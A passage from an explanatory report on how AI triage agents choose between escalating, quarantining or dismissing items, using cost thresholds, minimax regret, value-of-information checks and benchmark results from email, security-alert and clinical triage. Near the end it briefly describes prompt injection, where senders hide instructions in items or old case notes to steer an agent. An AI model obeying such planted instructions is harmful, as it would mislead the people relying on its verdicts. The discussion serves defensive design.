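The rules so far let an agent act or ask now, but not ask later. Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014), in *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, added a third folder for suspected spam, which the user could check. They calculated both of its boundaries from the costs of the possible decisions instead of setting them by intuition. The same approach works for escalation, quarantine and demotion.

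Let p be the chance that an item is important. The three actions then have these average costs:

Escalate: a

Quarantine: b + pD

Demote: pM

Here a is the loss from interrupting someone, and b is the smaller loss from looking at the item in a scheduled review. D is the average loss from the delay if the item is important, and M is the average loss if the agent demotes an important item. Demoting an unimportant item causes no loss.

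Demotion is cheaper than quarantine when pM < b + pD, that is, when

p < b/(M − D)

Escalation is cheaper than quarantine when a < b + pD, that is, when

p > (a − b)/D

Between these two values, the agent should quarantine.

Suppose that missing the deadline in the law firm's letter would mean 1,000 minutes of phone calls, paperwork and worry for the user. If the agent demotes the letter, the user has an even chance of finding it in time anyway, so M is 500 minutes. If the agent puts it in a weekly digest, the user has a 5% chance of overlooking it until it is too late, so D is 50 minutes. An interruption takes 3 minutes (a = 3), and a line in the digest takes 12 seconds to read (b = 0.2).

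The lower threshold is 0.2/450, or about 0.04%, and the upper one is 2.8/50, or 5.6%. The agent should demote the letter if its chance of being important is below about 1 in 2,250, and escalate it if the chance is above about 1 in 18. The table gives the average loss in minutes at three probabilities.

| Chance that the letter is important | Escalate | Quarantine | Demote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3 | 0.205 | 0.05 |
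| 1% | 3 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 3 | 5.2 | 50 |

Without quarantine, the agent would have to escalate everything above a/M, or 0.6%. A digest therefore spares the user an interruption for every item between 0.6% and 5.6%. It also shows the user items between 0.04% and 0.6%, which the agent would otherwise have demoted.

Quarantine isn't always worth having. The lower threshold is below the upper one only if

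b/a + D/M < 1

Quarantine can be the best choice only if two ratios add up to less than 1: the burden of a quarantine review divided by that of an interruption, and the loss from delay divided by the loss from demotion. For the letter, the sum is 0.067 + 0.1 = 0.167, well below 1. For an alert about an intruder who is currently copying files, waiting until tomorrow may lose 95% of what ignoring the alert would lose. If a quarantine review is a tenth as burdensome as an interruption, the sum is 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05, so the agent should choose between escalating and demoting.

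The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If missing the deadline would mean a loss of 10,000 minutes instead of 1,000, M and D both grow tenfold and both thresholds fall to a tenth. The agent should then escalate anything with more than a 0.56% chance of being important. This is a serious problem when the agent doesn't know the user's stakes, because an accurate probability can't correct a loss figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

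Human error matters less in this example. Suppose the user misjudges one in ten important letters after reading them, whether they arrived as interruptions or in the digest. These errors add the same amount to the costs of escalation and quarantine, so the boundary between those two actions stays at 5.6%. The boundary between quarantine and demotion rises only from 0.044% to 0.05%. The model also assumes that every interruption costs 3 minutes, although reviews cost more as a queue grows.

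### When the agent doesn't know the probability

All of this assumes the agent can estimate p, which it can't do for an unfamiliar item. In the two-class sketch, the classifier gave the law firm's letter a 0.25% chance of being important. With these costs, the agent would have put the letter in the digest, which may have been a reasonable place for it, but only by luck.

Yu and colleagues had their system raise its estimated chance of error to at least 50% when a day's measurements lay far from the training data. If the reviewer is always right, the system asks for a review on those days whenever a mistake costs more than twice as much as a review. They then applied the Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. The system marked every day at every station as unfamiliar and sent them all for review, at a cost of 1 unit a day.

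With perfect and unlimited review, the cautious default had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule had the lowest cost on the original river, but on the new rivers it sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days for review and never had the lowest cost. A cautious default works better than a confidence threshold when the classifier provides no useful information. However, the default sent every day for review, so it didn't help identify which days mattered most.

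With a floor of 50%, the agent would escalate the letter, since quarantining it would lose 25.2 minutes. That floor seems too high when most unfamiliar emails are receipts and sales pitches. A designer who can't defend a single number might be able to defend a range, such as 0.01% to 10%.

*Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing an action when a probability is known only to lie within a range. An action's *regret* is its expected loss minus that of the best action, given the true probability. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret within the range is smallest. The economist Charles Manski defends the rule in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), arguing that an action with a small maximum regret is close to the best whatever the true probability is.

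In this model the largest regret always falls at one end of the range, so the costs in the table are enough to work it out:

- If the agent demotes the letter, the worst case is a probability of 10%. Demotion costs 50 minutes and escalation would have cost 3, so the regret is 47.
- If it escalates, the worst case is 0.01%. Escalation costs 3 minutes and demotion would have cost 0.05, so the regret is 2.95.
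- If it quarantines, the worst case is 10% again. Quarantine costs 5.2 minutes and escalation would have cost 3, so the regret is 2.2.

Quarantine has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. A more pessimistic rule, *minimax loss*, compares worst-case losses instead of regrets. These are 3 minutes for escalation, 5.2 for quarantine and 50 for demotion, so this rule selects escalation. Manski notes that critics have called minimax loss "ultrapessimistic", and it does seem too cautious for triage because it doesn't account for how many interruptions would be pointless if most of these items turned out to be junk.

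The agent can do better still by choosing at random. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski shows that when it is unclear which of two actions is better, the minimax-regret choice is always a random mixture of them. Here the best mixture is to escalate about 41% of such letters and quarantine the rest, which cuts the maximum regret to about 1.3 minutes. But a user might reasonably object if the agent treated two identical letters differently, and a fixed rule is easier to explain.

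### The case for a prior

A Bayesian would say that the designer should put a *prior* distribution over the possible values of p, rather than only a range, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Minimising expected regret would lead to the same choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that, with a prior, this is the same as maximising expected payoff, because the loss from the ideal action doesn't depend on what the agent does.

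The expected loss from each of the three actions is linear in p, so only the average of the prior matters. If the designer considers every value of p between 0.01% and 10% equally likely, the average is about 5%, and quarantine has the lowest expected loss, at 2.7 minutes. If the designer gives equal weight to each power of ten, so that 0.01% to 0.1% is as likely as 1% to 10%, the average is about 1.4%, and quarantine still has the lowest expected loss, at 0.9 minutes.

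If the range extends to 20%, the two priors lead to different actions. The first has an average of 10%, which favours escalation, while the second has an average of 2.6%, which favours quarantine. Both are ordinary ways of expressing ignorance, and nothing in the letter shows which is right. Manski makes this objection in general terms in the 2019 paper. He accepts using a prior that someone finds credible but says that Bayesians have long struggled to give guidance on how to choose one.

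The designer can also choose a rule between these positions. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* describes a family of rules that use a set of priors. The regret version is the ordinary Bayesian rule when the set contains one prior and minimax regret when it contains every possible prior. A designer who is sure that large probabilities are rarer than small ones, but not how much rarer, could use a set between these extremes.

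### Where the range comes from

Minimax regret doesn't require a prior, but it does require a range of probabilities, and the upper end of that range largely determines the result. With the lower end at 0.01%, an agent using this rule demotes the item if the upper end is below about 0.08%, quarantines it if the upper end is between about 0.08% and 11.5%, and escalates it if the upper end is higher. Two designers who set the upper end at 10% and 12% would therefore build agents that behave differently, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. If the range is 0% to 100%, the agent always escalates, so it would interrupt the user with every unfamiliar item.

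The choice can even depend on an option that the agent won't take. If the upper end is 11.4%, quarantine has a maximum regret of 2.9 minutes and escalation 2.95, so the rule chooses quarantine. If demoting the letter is no longer an option, the best alternative to escalation at 0.01% becomes quarantine. Escalation's maximum regret then falls to about 2.8 minutes, and the rule switches to escalation. A Bayesian's choice would not change in this way.

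These objections matter less for triage because the disputed choices lead to similar losses. Near 11.5%, escalation and quarantine differ by a fraction of a minute in maximum regret. The case against demotion is much stronger under this rule, since demotion does badly for any range that includes even a modest chance of importance. The upper end of the range matters more if the true probability could be very high, because at 50% quarantine would lose 22 more minutes than escalation.

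Manski insists that the range should not be arbitrary. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the list of possibilities in a decision as subjective but says that it must be credible, and shows how to get bounds from incomplete data without guessing at what is missing. Suppose the user has received 200 first letters from firms they had never dealt with, and opened 190, of which four mattered. The share of all 200 that mattered is then between 2%, if none of the ten unopened letters did, and 7%, if all of them did.

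With a range of 2% to 7%, the maximum regret is 0.7 minutes for quarantine and 1.8 for escalation, so the agent should quarantine. If the user had left 20 letters unopened and still found four important ones, the range would be 2% to 12%, and the agent should escalate. The width of the range equals the share of letters left unopened, so each additional letter the user opens narrows it. The method works even though no two of these letters are alike, but the new item must belong to some group of earlier items. The method also ignores chance variation, which matters with only 200 letters.

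No range covers possibilities that nobody has thought of. Manski says that decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and assumes that the decision maker has listed everything that could happen. A designer who assumes that the harm from missing a letter is at most 1,000 minutes of the user's time has left out the possibility that the user could lose their house. This is a reason to show unfamiliar items to a person eventually, even when the calculation narrowly favours demotion, because the person may recognise a danger that the designer didn't list.

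### The thresholds language models use

An agent built on a language model often has no cost rule in its software, so the model decides for itself whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what rule such models follow. They had eight models predict decisions that people had already made in real life, so that they could compare each prediction with the human decision. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. A fifth set of decisions, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as an extra check.

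In each test, the model first made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In most tests it also received an accuracy signal, a sentence about how well a simple rule predicted similar cases. For example, it might be told that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the signal to find the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they called the model's implicit threshold.

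All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The last column of the table shows how many times worse a mistake would have to be than a review for each threshold to be best, based on the rule 1 − c_l/c_w.

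| Model | Implicit threshold | Ratio of error cost to review cost at which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The models weren't told how bad each kind of mistake would be in these tests, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would have changed its escalation policy considerably without deciding to. Caution didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. Developers have released stronger models since, so these numbers will become outdated, but the differences between models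 are a good reason to measure a new model's threshold before relying on it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the signal, they took its estimate to be the stated accuracy at which it had escalated 30% with the signal. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

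GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of its accuracy, 80%, was close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. Models' confidence in their accuracy was also largely unrelated to how often they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated most of the time.

The measure is indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons other than doubt about its accuracy. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the self-driving car dilemmas, and the signal made little difference. This suggests that they were responding to the kind of question at least as much as to the odds of getting it right.

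### Teaching a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when the signal gives an accuracy below 75% and implement its prediction when the accuracy is higher. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

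| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs made almost no difference unless it was also allowed to reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen either, because its predictions improved but it escalated less often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, possibly because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. With both changes, the two models still chose wrongly about one time in five and one time in eight, though the problem takes only one multiplication to solve. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so these error rates are rough.

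Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, worked much better. Qwen3.5-9B learned from examples that spelled out the calculation. It learned to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was more than 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should implement its prediction. After training at ratios from 2 to 50, it made almost no mistakes. It was also right every time on the film recommendations, which were not in its training examples.

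When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 100% to about 84%. The model still did the calculation correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, which was systematically too high.

For a triage agent, this is the most important result in the study, because nobody can supply an accuracy figure for an unfamiliar item. The 84% also overstates how well the model chooses. At a cost ratio of 50, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% accurate, so a made-up figure of 80% leads to the same choice as a true figure of 65%. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold of 75% is close to the made-up figures, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

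In the mailbox example, demoting an important letter does 167 times as much harm as an interruption. If the agent can only act or ask, a made-up accuracy of 80% would not change how it handles the law firm's letter, because it would escalate the letter anyway. It would also escalate every newsletter that came without a signal. If the agent can also quarantine items, a made-up figure could lead to the wrong action, because the agent has to judge whether the letter's chance of being important is above or below 5.6%, and the figure could put it on either side.

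## Gathering more evidence before closing an item

An agent that can't tell whether an item matters may be able to find out more before it acts. It can look up context in other records, ask the sender, or pass the item to a stronger model. Each of these takes time or money, and the effort is wasted if the agent would do the same thing whatever it found.

### When a check is worth making

The *value of information* is the amount by which a check reduces the expected loss:

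value of a check = (expected loss from the best action now) − (expected loss if the agent chooses after seeing the result)

An agent should make the check only if this value is greater than its cost, including any harm from the delay.

Suppose the law firm's letter has a 1% chance of being important. With the losses used earlier, the best action is to quarantine it, at an average loss of 0.7 minutes. The agent could also search a public court register for the letter's reference number. Suppose the search would find a match for 80% of important letters and 5% of unimportant ones, such as mass mailings about real cases.

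Of 10,000 letters like this one, 100 matter. The search finds a match for 80 of those and for 495 of the others, so a letter with a match has a 13.9% chance of being important. That is above the 5.6% threshold, so the agent should escalate it. A letter without a match has a 0.2% chance and stays in quarantine. The average loss falls to 0.46 minutes, which makes the search worth about 14 seconds of the user's time. An agent that can run the search alone should do so, but it shouldn't ask the user to spend a minute logging in to the register.

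If the search also found a match for 20% of unimportant letters, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would quarantine the letter whatever the result. A match would raise the chance that the letter is important to only 3.9%, and no match would lower it to 0.25%.

A check is worth more when the item is close to a threshold. If the letter had a 5% chance of being important, the original search would be worth about 1.8 minutes.

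Shaikh points out that an agent can't expect evidence to move its estimate in a particular direction. In the first example, the two possible estimates, 13.9% and 0.2%, still average 1% when weighted by how often they occur. The evidence is valuable because the agent can act differently depending on the result. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if the share price is as likely to fall as to rise.

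### Five ways to investigate an alert

Security teams have tested this kind of investigation most directly, because the activity behind an alert usually leaves traces in other logs. Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark from recordings of a simulated company network during a four-day attack. They replayed the recordings through a working log-search system and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and then escalated or dismissed the alert.

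They compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools.

| Approach | Procedure | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| ReAct | chooses each search in light of the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 51.1% |
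| Chain-of-Verification | investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 70.2% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

The agents missed different attacks. All five caught the same 32 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed the same 26. A security team that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them escalated would have caught 199 attacks, or 88%, but would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts. Disagreement among differently organised agents is therefore a useful warning here, although running five agents on every alert is expensive.

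### Why an empty search proves little

The agents did worst when their searches returned nothing. In those cases, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. ReAct dismissed 98.6% when it had found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search had returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

How much an empty search should reassure an agent depends on what the search would have returned if the alert were part of an attack. Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack after an empty search:

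P(attack | nothing found) = P(nothing found | attack) × P(attack) / P(nothing found)

Suppose 20 of 100 alerts come from attacks. A well-aimed search returns nothing for 76 of the 80 harmless alerts but for only one of the 20 caused by attacks. Of the 77 alerts with empty results, one comes from an attack. An empty result therefore lowers the chance of an attack from 20% to 1.3%, and the agent can reasonably dismiss the alert.

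Suppose the agent instead searches the wrong hour of the logs. The search again returns nothing for 76 harmless alerts, but also nothing for 18 of the 20 attacks. An alert with an empty result now has a 19% chance of being an attack (18 out of 94), almost the same as before the search. Both searches produce the same empty result, so the agent has to judge how likely each search was to find something.

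In ALERT-BENCH, an empty search gave agents little information about whether an alert was an attack. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal. Of these, 211 (18.4%) concerned attacks, about the same as the share of attacks in the whole sample (18.0%).

This habit is hard to notice because most alerts are harmless. The other 937 dismissals were correct, so an agent that closed every alert after an empty search would have been right more than 80% of the time. In a real security operations centre, where attacks are much rarer, it would almost always seem right.

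More searching didn't fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. A second empty search adds little evidence if it repeats the first one's mistake, such as a wrong hour or a misspelled username.

Agents are especially likely to misread an empty search result when an item is unfamiliar. Suppose a mailbox agent receives a law firm's first letter and searches old mail for the firm's name. It will find nothing whether the letter is about a lawsuit or a special offer on wills, so the result shouldn't change its estimate of the letter's importance. A search of the official register of law firms is more useful. A genuine firm would almost certainly be listed, so an empty result would be strong evidence of fraud.

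### Reviewing the decision

Two of the five approaches had the agent check its own work, and both introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 right ones wrong.

After the review, Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, but it caught six fewer attacks. Chain-of-Verification reversed many of its decisions to escalate, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting the evidence it already had.

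The agents also put no more effort into dismissals than into escalations, although a dismissed alert may get no further review. Four of the five approaches retrieved fewer useful results before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to address these problems. It divides the work among four components:

1. An investigator decides what evidence it needs. After at most five searches, it must propose a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
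2. A search component, which is ordinary software, runs the searches. It records separately whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run.
3. A challenger receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
4. A judge either decides or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a total of three.

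The judge needs concrete evidence of malice to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself to justify dismissal.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts, and only 12 of them were false alarms. Those 230 were 18.4% of all alerts, barely more than the share that were attacks. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert cost about $0.11 and took 12.7 seconds, a delay that would rarely matter.

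The challenger and judge don't seem to explain the drop in misses. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's proposals, all of them false alarms. Without that step, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12 but would have missed the same seven attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone caught 50, as many as the full system did.

The investigator's instructions may account for much of the improvement. The instructions stated that a wrong dismissal is far worse than a wrong escalation, that finding nothing is not evidence that an item is harmless, and that the investigator should try other search terms and time windows. Most teams could add similar instructions to an existing agent in an afternoon. However, the tests didn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of AIDA's other changes.

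The result also depends on the model. On the smaller test, the full system did as well with the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 9.3% of attacks.

### How new the attacks were

The benchmark provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Two detection rules that respond to web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Tools triggered them by trying long lists of web addresses and looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. AIDA caught 217 of these 220 alerts but missed four of the other five.

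No harmless alert in the sample came from either of those two rules. A filter that escalated everything from them and dismissed the rest would have caught 97.8% of attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody would have known this in advance, and in another network the same rules might produce mostly harmless alerts. Still, an agent could score well on this sample by recognising one kind of event.

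Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. One instruction is that, for scanning and similar events, the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack. That advice is good for this sample but might not apply to another.

A second test, on a different recording whose attacks included password cracking and data theft, was more encouraging. With no changes to its instructions, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. It missed the other one because the investigator searched for a web address that occurred only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, so the challenger and judge had no further evidence with which to correct the investigator, and all three agreed to dismiss it.

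### Allowing an "uncertain" verdict

The agents in ALERT-BENCH had to escalate or dismiss every alert. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an agent that could also answer "uncertain" or ask for one more round of investigation.

The agent started with an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". It could choose from a set of prepared searches, write one of its own, and look for keywords in 30 minutes of a web server's logs. Only one of the two sets of logs included an attack. Four models investigated each set 100 times.

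Without the searches, no model classified the attack as malicious. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost always returned "uncertain", which was reasonable given how little evidence they had, but Gemma 3 classified everything as benign. The table shows the verdicts when the agent could search.

| Model | Attack: "malicious" | Attack: "uncertain" | Harmless: "benign" | Harmless: "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
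| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 6% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 15% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 2% | 85% | 14% |

No model classified the attack as benign more than 4% of the time, so the extra verdict gave the models a safer option than dismissal when evidence was limited.

GPT-5-mini never cleared the harmless logs. It requested a second round in 98 of 100 runs and still answered "uncertain" after all of them. If analysts had to review every uncertain case, GPT-5-mini would save them no work on false alarms. But its answers separated the two sets of logs perfectly, so a team that escalated logs marked "malicious" and quarantined those marked "uncertain" would have handled both sets correctly. How a team should use an "uncertain" verdict therefore depends on when the model gives it.

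Eilertsen and colleagues tested each model on one attack and one imagined alert. Their percentages measure how consistently each model judged the same two cases, and are very weak evidence of how it would judge others.

### Adding local context

Logs record what happened but often don't show whether it was normal for that person or organisation. The software company Elastic reports that its own security team raised the accuracy of its AI verdicts from 60% to 92% without changing the model. It did so by giving its agents three kinds of context:

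- a guide to each detection rule, written by the engineers who created it
- staff records showing, for example, whether the user had joined in the last 90 days or was about to leave
- the verdicts and notes with which analysts had closed alerts from the same rule over the previous 30 days

Ordinary database queries fetch this information before an agent sees the alert, which is faster and cheaper than having a model search for it.

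The improvement is plausible, because outsiders often lack local knowledge. However, Elastic counts a verdict as accurate when it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case. Analysts see the AI's verdict first and can accept it with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", so some of the agreement may come from analysts accepting verdicts they haven't checked. Elastic also doesn't report misses and false alarms separately, so an agent could reach 92% while missing most of the rare attacks.

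Past cases are also least helpful for unfamiliar items. A new rule has no history, and an old rule's history can mislead. For example, a new kind of attack could trigger a rule for which 48 of the last 50 alerts were harmless, and the agent would have good reason to expect that this one is harmless too. The agent's instructions say to treat the analysts' verdicts as the truth, so an analyst's mistake could also influence later verdicts.

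### Asking the sender

The sender usually knows the most about a message or call. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes three settings for calls from unknown numbers. "Never" lets the phone ring as usual, which amounts to escalation. "Silence" sends the call to voicemail and lists it among recent calls. "Ask Reason for Calling" has the phone answer silently and ask for the caller's name and reason. The phone then rings and shows the reply so the user can decide whether to pick up.

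The question helps because, according to MacRumors, a doctor or delivery service can identify itself, while robocallers are likely to hang up. A genuine caller would probably have answered, so a hang-up is informative, unlike most of the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH.

It isn't conclusive, since a hospital's automated reminder may not be able to answer questions. Twilio's *What Businesses Need to Know About iOS 26* (2025), which describes a test version of the software, adds that if a caller stays on the line but says nothing, the phone rings after 30 seconds. The phone therefore escalates a silent call, whereas the security agents mostly dismissed items.

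Earlier, *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* used 21 college students to test an assistant that questioned callers before forwarding their calls.

 The 2020 paper had the students make and receive calls, check what the assistant had blocked, and answer questions about the experience.

Asking also burdens wanted callers. Small (2026), in *Why Billionaires and VCs Are Annoyed by Apple's Latest iPhone Feature*, reports that wealthy executives, who once relied on assistants to screen their calls, now have trouble reaching each other. The delay is short for a phone call, but a mailbox agent that wrote back to the law firm and waited three days for a reply would use up almost a third of the time before the deadline. If the letter was a phishing message, writing back would also show the sender that the address was in use.

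### Asking a stronger model

An agent can also pass a doubtful item to a larger, more expensive model. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this in text-based games where a model has to complete household tasks or find its way through a grid. A small model proposed each action. If the probabilities the small model gave to its own words were too low, a larger model chose the action instead.

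In the household game, one small model succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% of the time when it handed its least certain decisions, about 15% of the total, to a larger model. The larger model alone succeeded 78.3% of the time, so the combination did at least as well at a fraction of the cost.

However, handing over decisions at random achieved about 70% of the improvement, raising success to 77.0%. A game has many steps, and an occasional good move can rescue a failing run. A triage agent often makes only one decision about an item, so handing over a random 15% of items would give the larger model a chance to correct only about 15% of the misses.

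Choosing items by uncertainty should do better than that, but the small model will never escalate an item it confidently misclassifies, like the law firm's letter in the two-class sketch. Shaikh identifies such errors as the main way these systems fail.

A stronger model is most useful when it can recognise a kind of item that the small model cannot. For example, it might identify a notice to creditors, but it would have no more information than the small model about how much the notice matters to the user.

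### When senders supply the evidence

Much of the evidence an agent reads comes from the sender, who may want a particular result. *iOS 26 Update Best Practices*, a guide for political campaigns and survey organisations, advises them to write a clear and trustworthy greeting for the iPhone's screening system. Such a greeting may be honest, but it makes the screening question less informative.

Suppose 20 of 100 unknown callers are people the user wants to hear from, and 18 of those 20 give a good answer. If eight of the 80 unwanted callers also give a good answer, there is a 69% chance that a caller who gives one is wanted (18 out of 26). If 48 of the unwanted callers learn to give one, the chance falls to 27% (18 out of 66).

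Senders can also try to control the agent directly through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in an item in the hope that a language model will follow them. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has this weakness. Elastic gives the agent that reads past cases no tools, and says this ensures that injected content cannot override the agent's behaviour. That claim seems too strong, because the agent passes its notes to another agent that can run searches, and a misleading comment in an old case could end up in those notes.

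Marketers and phishers want attention, so they add signs of urgency, and an agent that trusts those signs will raise more false alarms. But intruders want the agent to close the alert, so they imitate normal activity or delete the logs that would expose them. An agent that treats an empty search as proof that an item is harmless makes it easier for them to go undetected.

Evidence is more reliable when the sender doesn't control it. A phisher can copy a real firm's letterhead, and the firm's entry in the official register would then seem to confirm the letter. To find out whether the firm sent it, the agent or the user would have to call the firm on the number in the register, because the number on the letter may belong to the phisher.

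## Escalating to a person: evidence from clinical triage

A triage agent can hand an item to a person when no further check would help or there is no time for one. Emergency departments have used a version of this policy for decades, and researchers have counted its misses and false alarms across millions of visits.

### How nurses sort patients

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A nurse makes up to four decisions in order:

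1. If the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, the nurse assigns level 1.
2. If the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress, the nurse assigns level 2.
3. Otherwise the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Patients who need none get level 5, those who need one get level 4, and the rest get level 3.
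4. The nurse then checks the vital signs. If an adult's heart rate is above 100, for example, the nurse reconsiders and may choose a more urgent level.

Several of these rules favour urgency when there is doubt. Abnormal vital signs can make a patient's triage level more urgent, but normal ones don't make it less urgent. A baby under a month old with a temperature above 38°C gets at least level 2. For children older than three months, a fever with no obvious source is a reason to consider level 2 or 3. By contrast, the security agents in ALERT-BENCH usually closed an alert when their searches found nothing.

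The handbook also keeps the patient's risk separate from the department's capacity. It says it is dangerous for colleagues to press a nurse to downgrade a patient because beds or staff are short. An earlier handbook from the Emergency Nurses Association headed the second decision "Should the Patient Wait?". The 2023 edition dropped that kind of wording because nurses had been judging patients by the number of free beds. A triage agent needs the same separation, because a long queue may be a reason to handle a doubtful email differently, but it doesn't make the email less likely to matter.

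Nurses often choose the wrong triage level. The handbook cites studies in which they chose the right one 59% of the time, and another in which they got the second decision right about 43% of the time. More experienced nurses tended to under-triage and less experienced ones to over-triage.

Low-priority patients at level 5 may wait for hours, but a clinician sees them if they stay, so a waiting room is closer to quarantine than to demotion. An online symptom checker that advises someone to stay at home is closer to demotion, because nobody looks at the case again unless the person comes back.

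### The surgeons' targets

Ambulance crews have to choose between a trauma centre and an ordinary hospital, and the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets targets for their error rates. Under-triage of up to 5% is acceptable if it is defined as severely injured patients going to a hospital that isn't a trauma centre. If the definition includes only those patients who then died of preventable causes, the target is 1% or less. The acceptable range for over-triage is 25% to 35%.

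The College prioritises avoiding misses because delayed treatment can kill or disable a patient, whereas over-triage does the patient little medical harm and mainly costs money and burdens trauma centres. It makes an exception for mass-casualty disasters, where over-triage can reduce other patients' chances of survival.

The two percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Over-triage is the share of patients sent to a trauma centre who didn't need one. Hospitals use a similar calculation for calling out the full trauma team, and there under-triage is the share of patients *without* a full team who turned out to need it. A Swedish study, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, shows how much this matters. Under the older of the two sets of criteria it compared, the results were:

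| | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team called | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| Full team not called | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |

Under-triage was 4.8% (50 of 1,037), which meets the 5% target. But only 93 patients were severely injured, and 50 of them (53.8%) didn't get the full team. Over-triage was 71.3%, about twice the upper limit.

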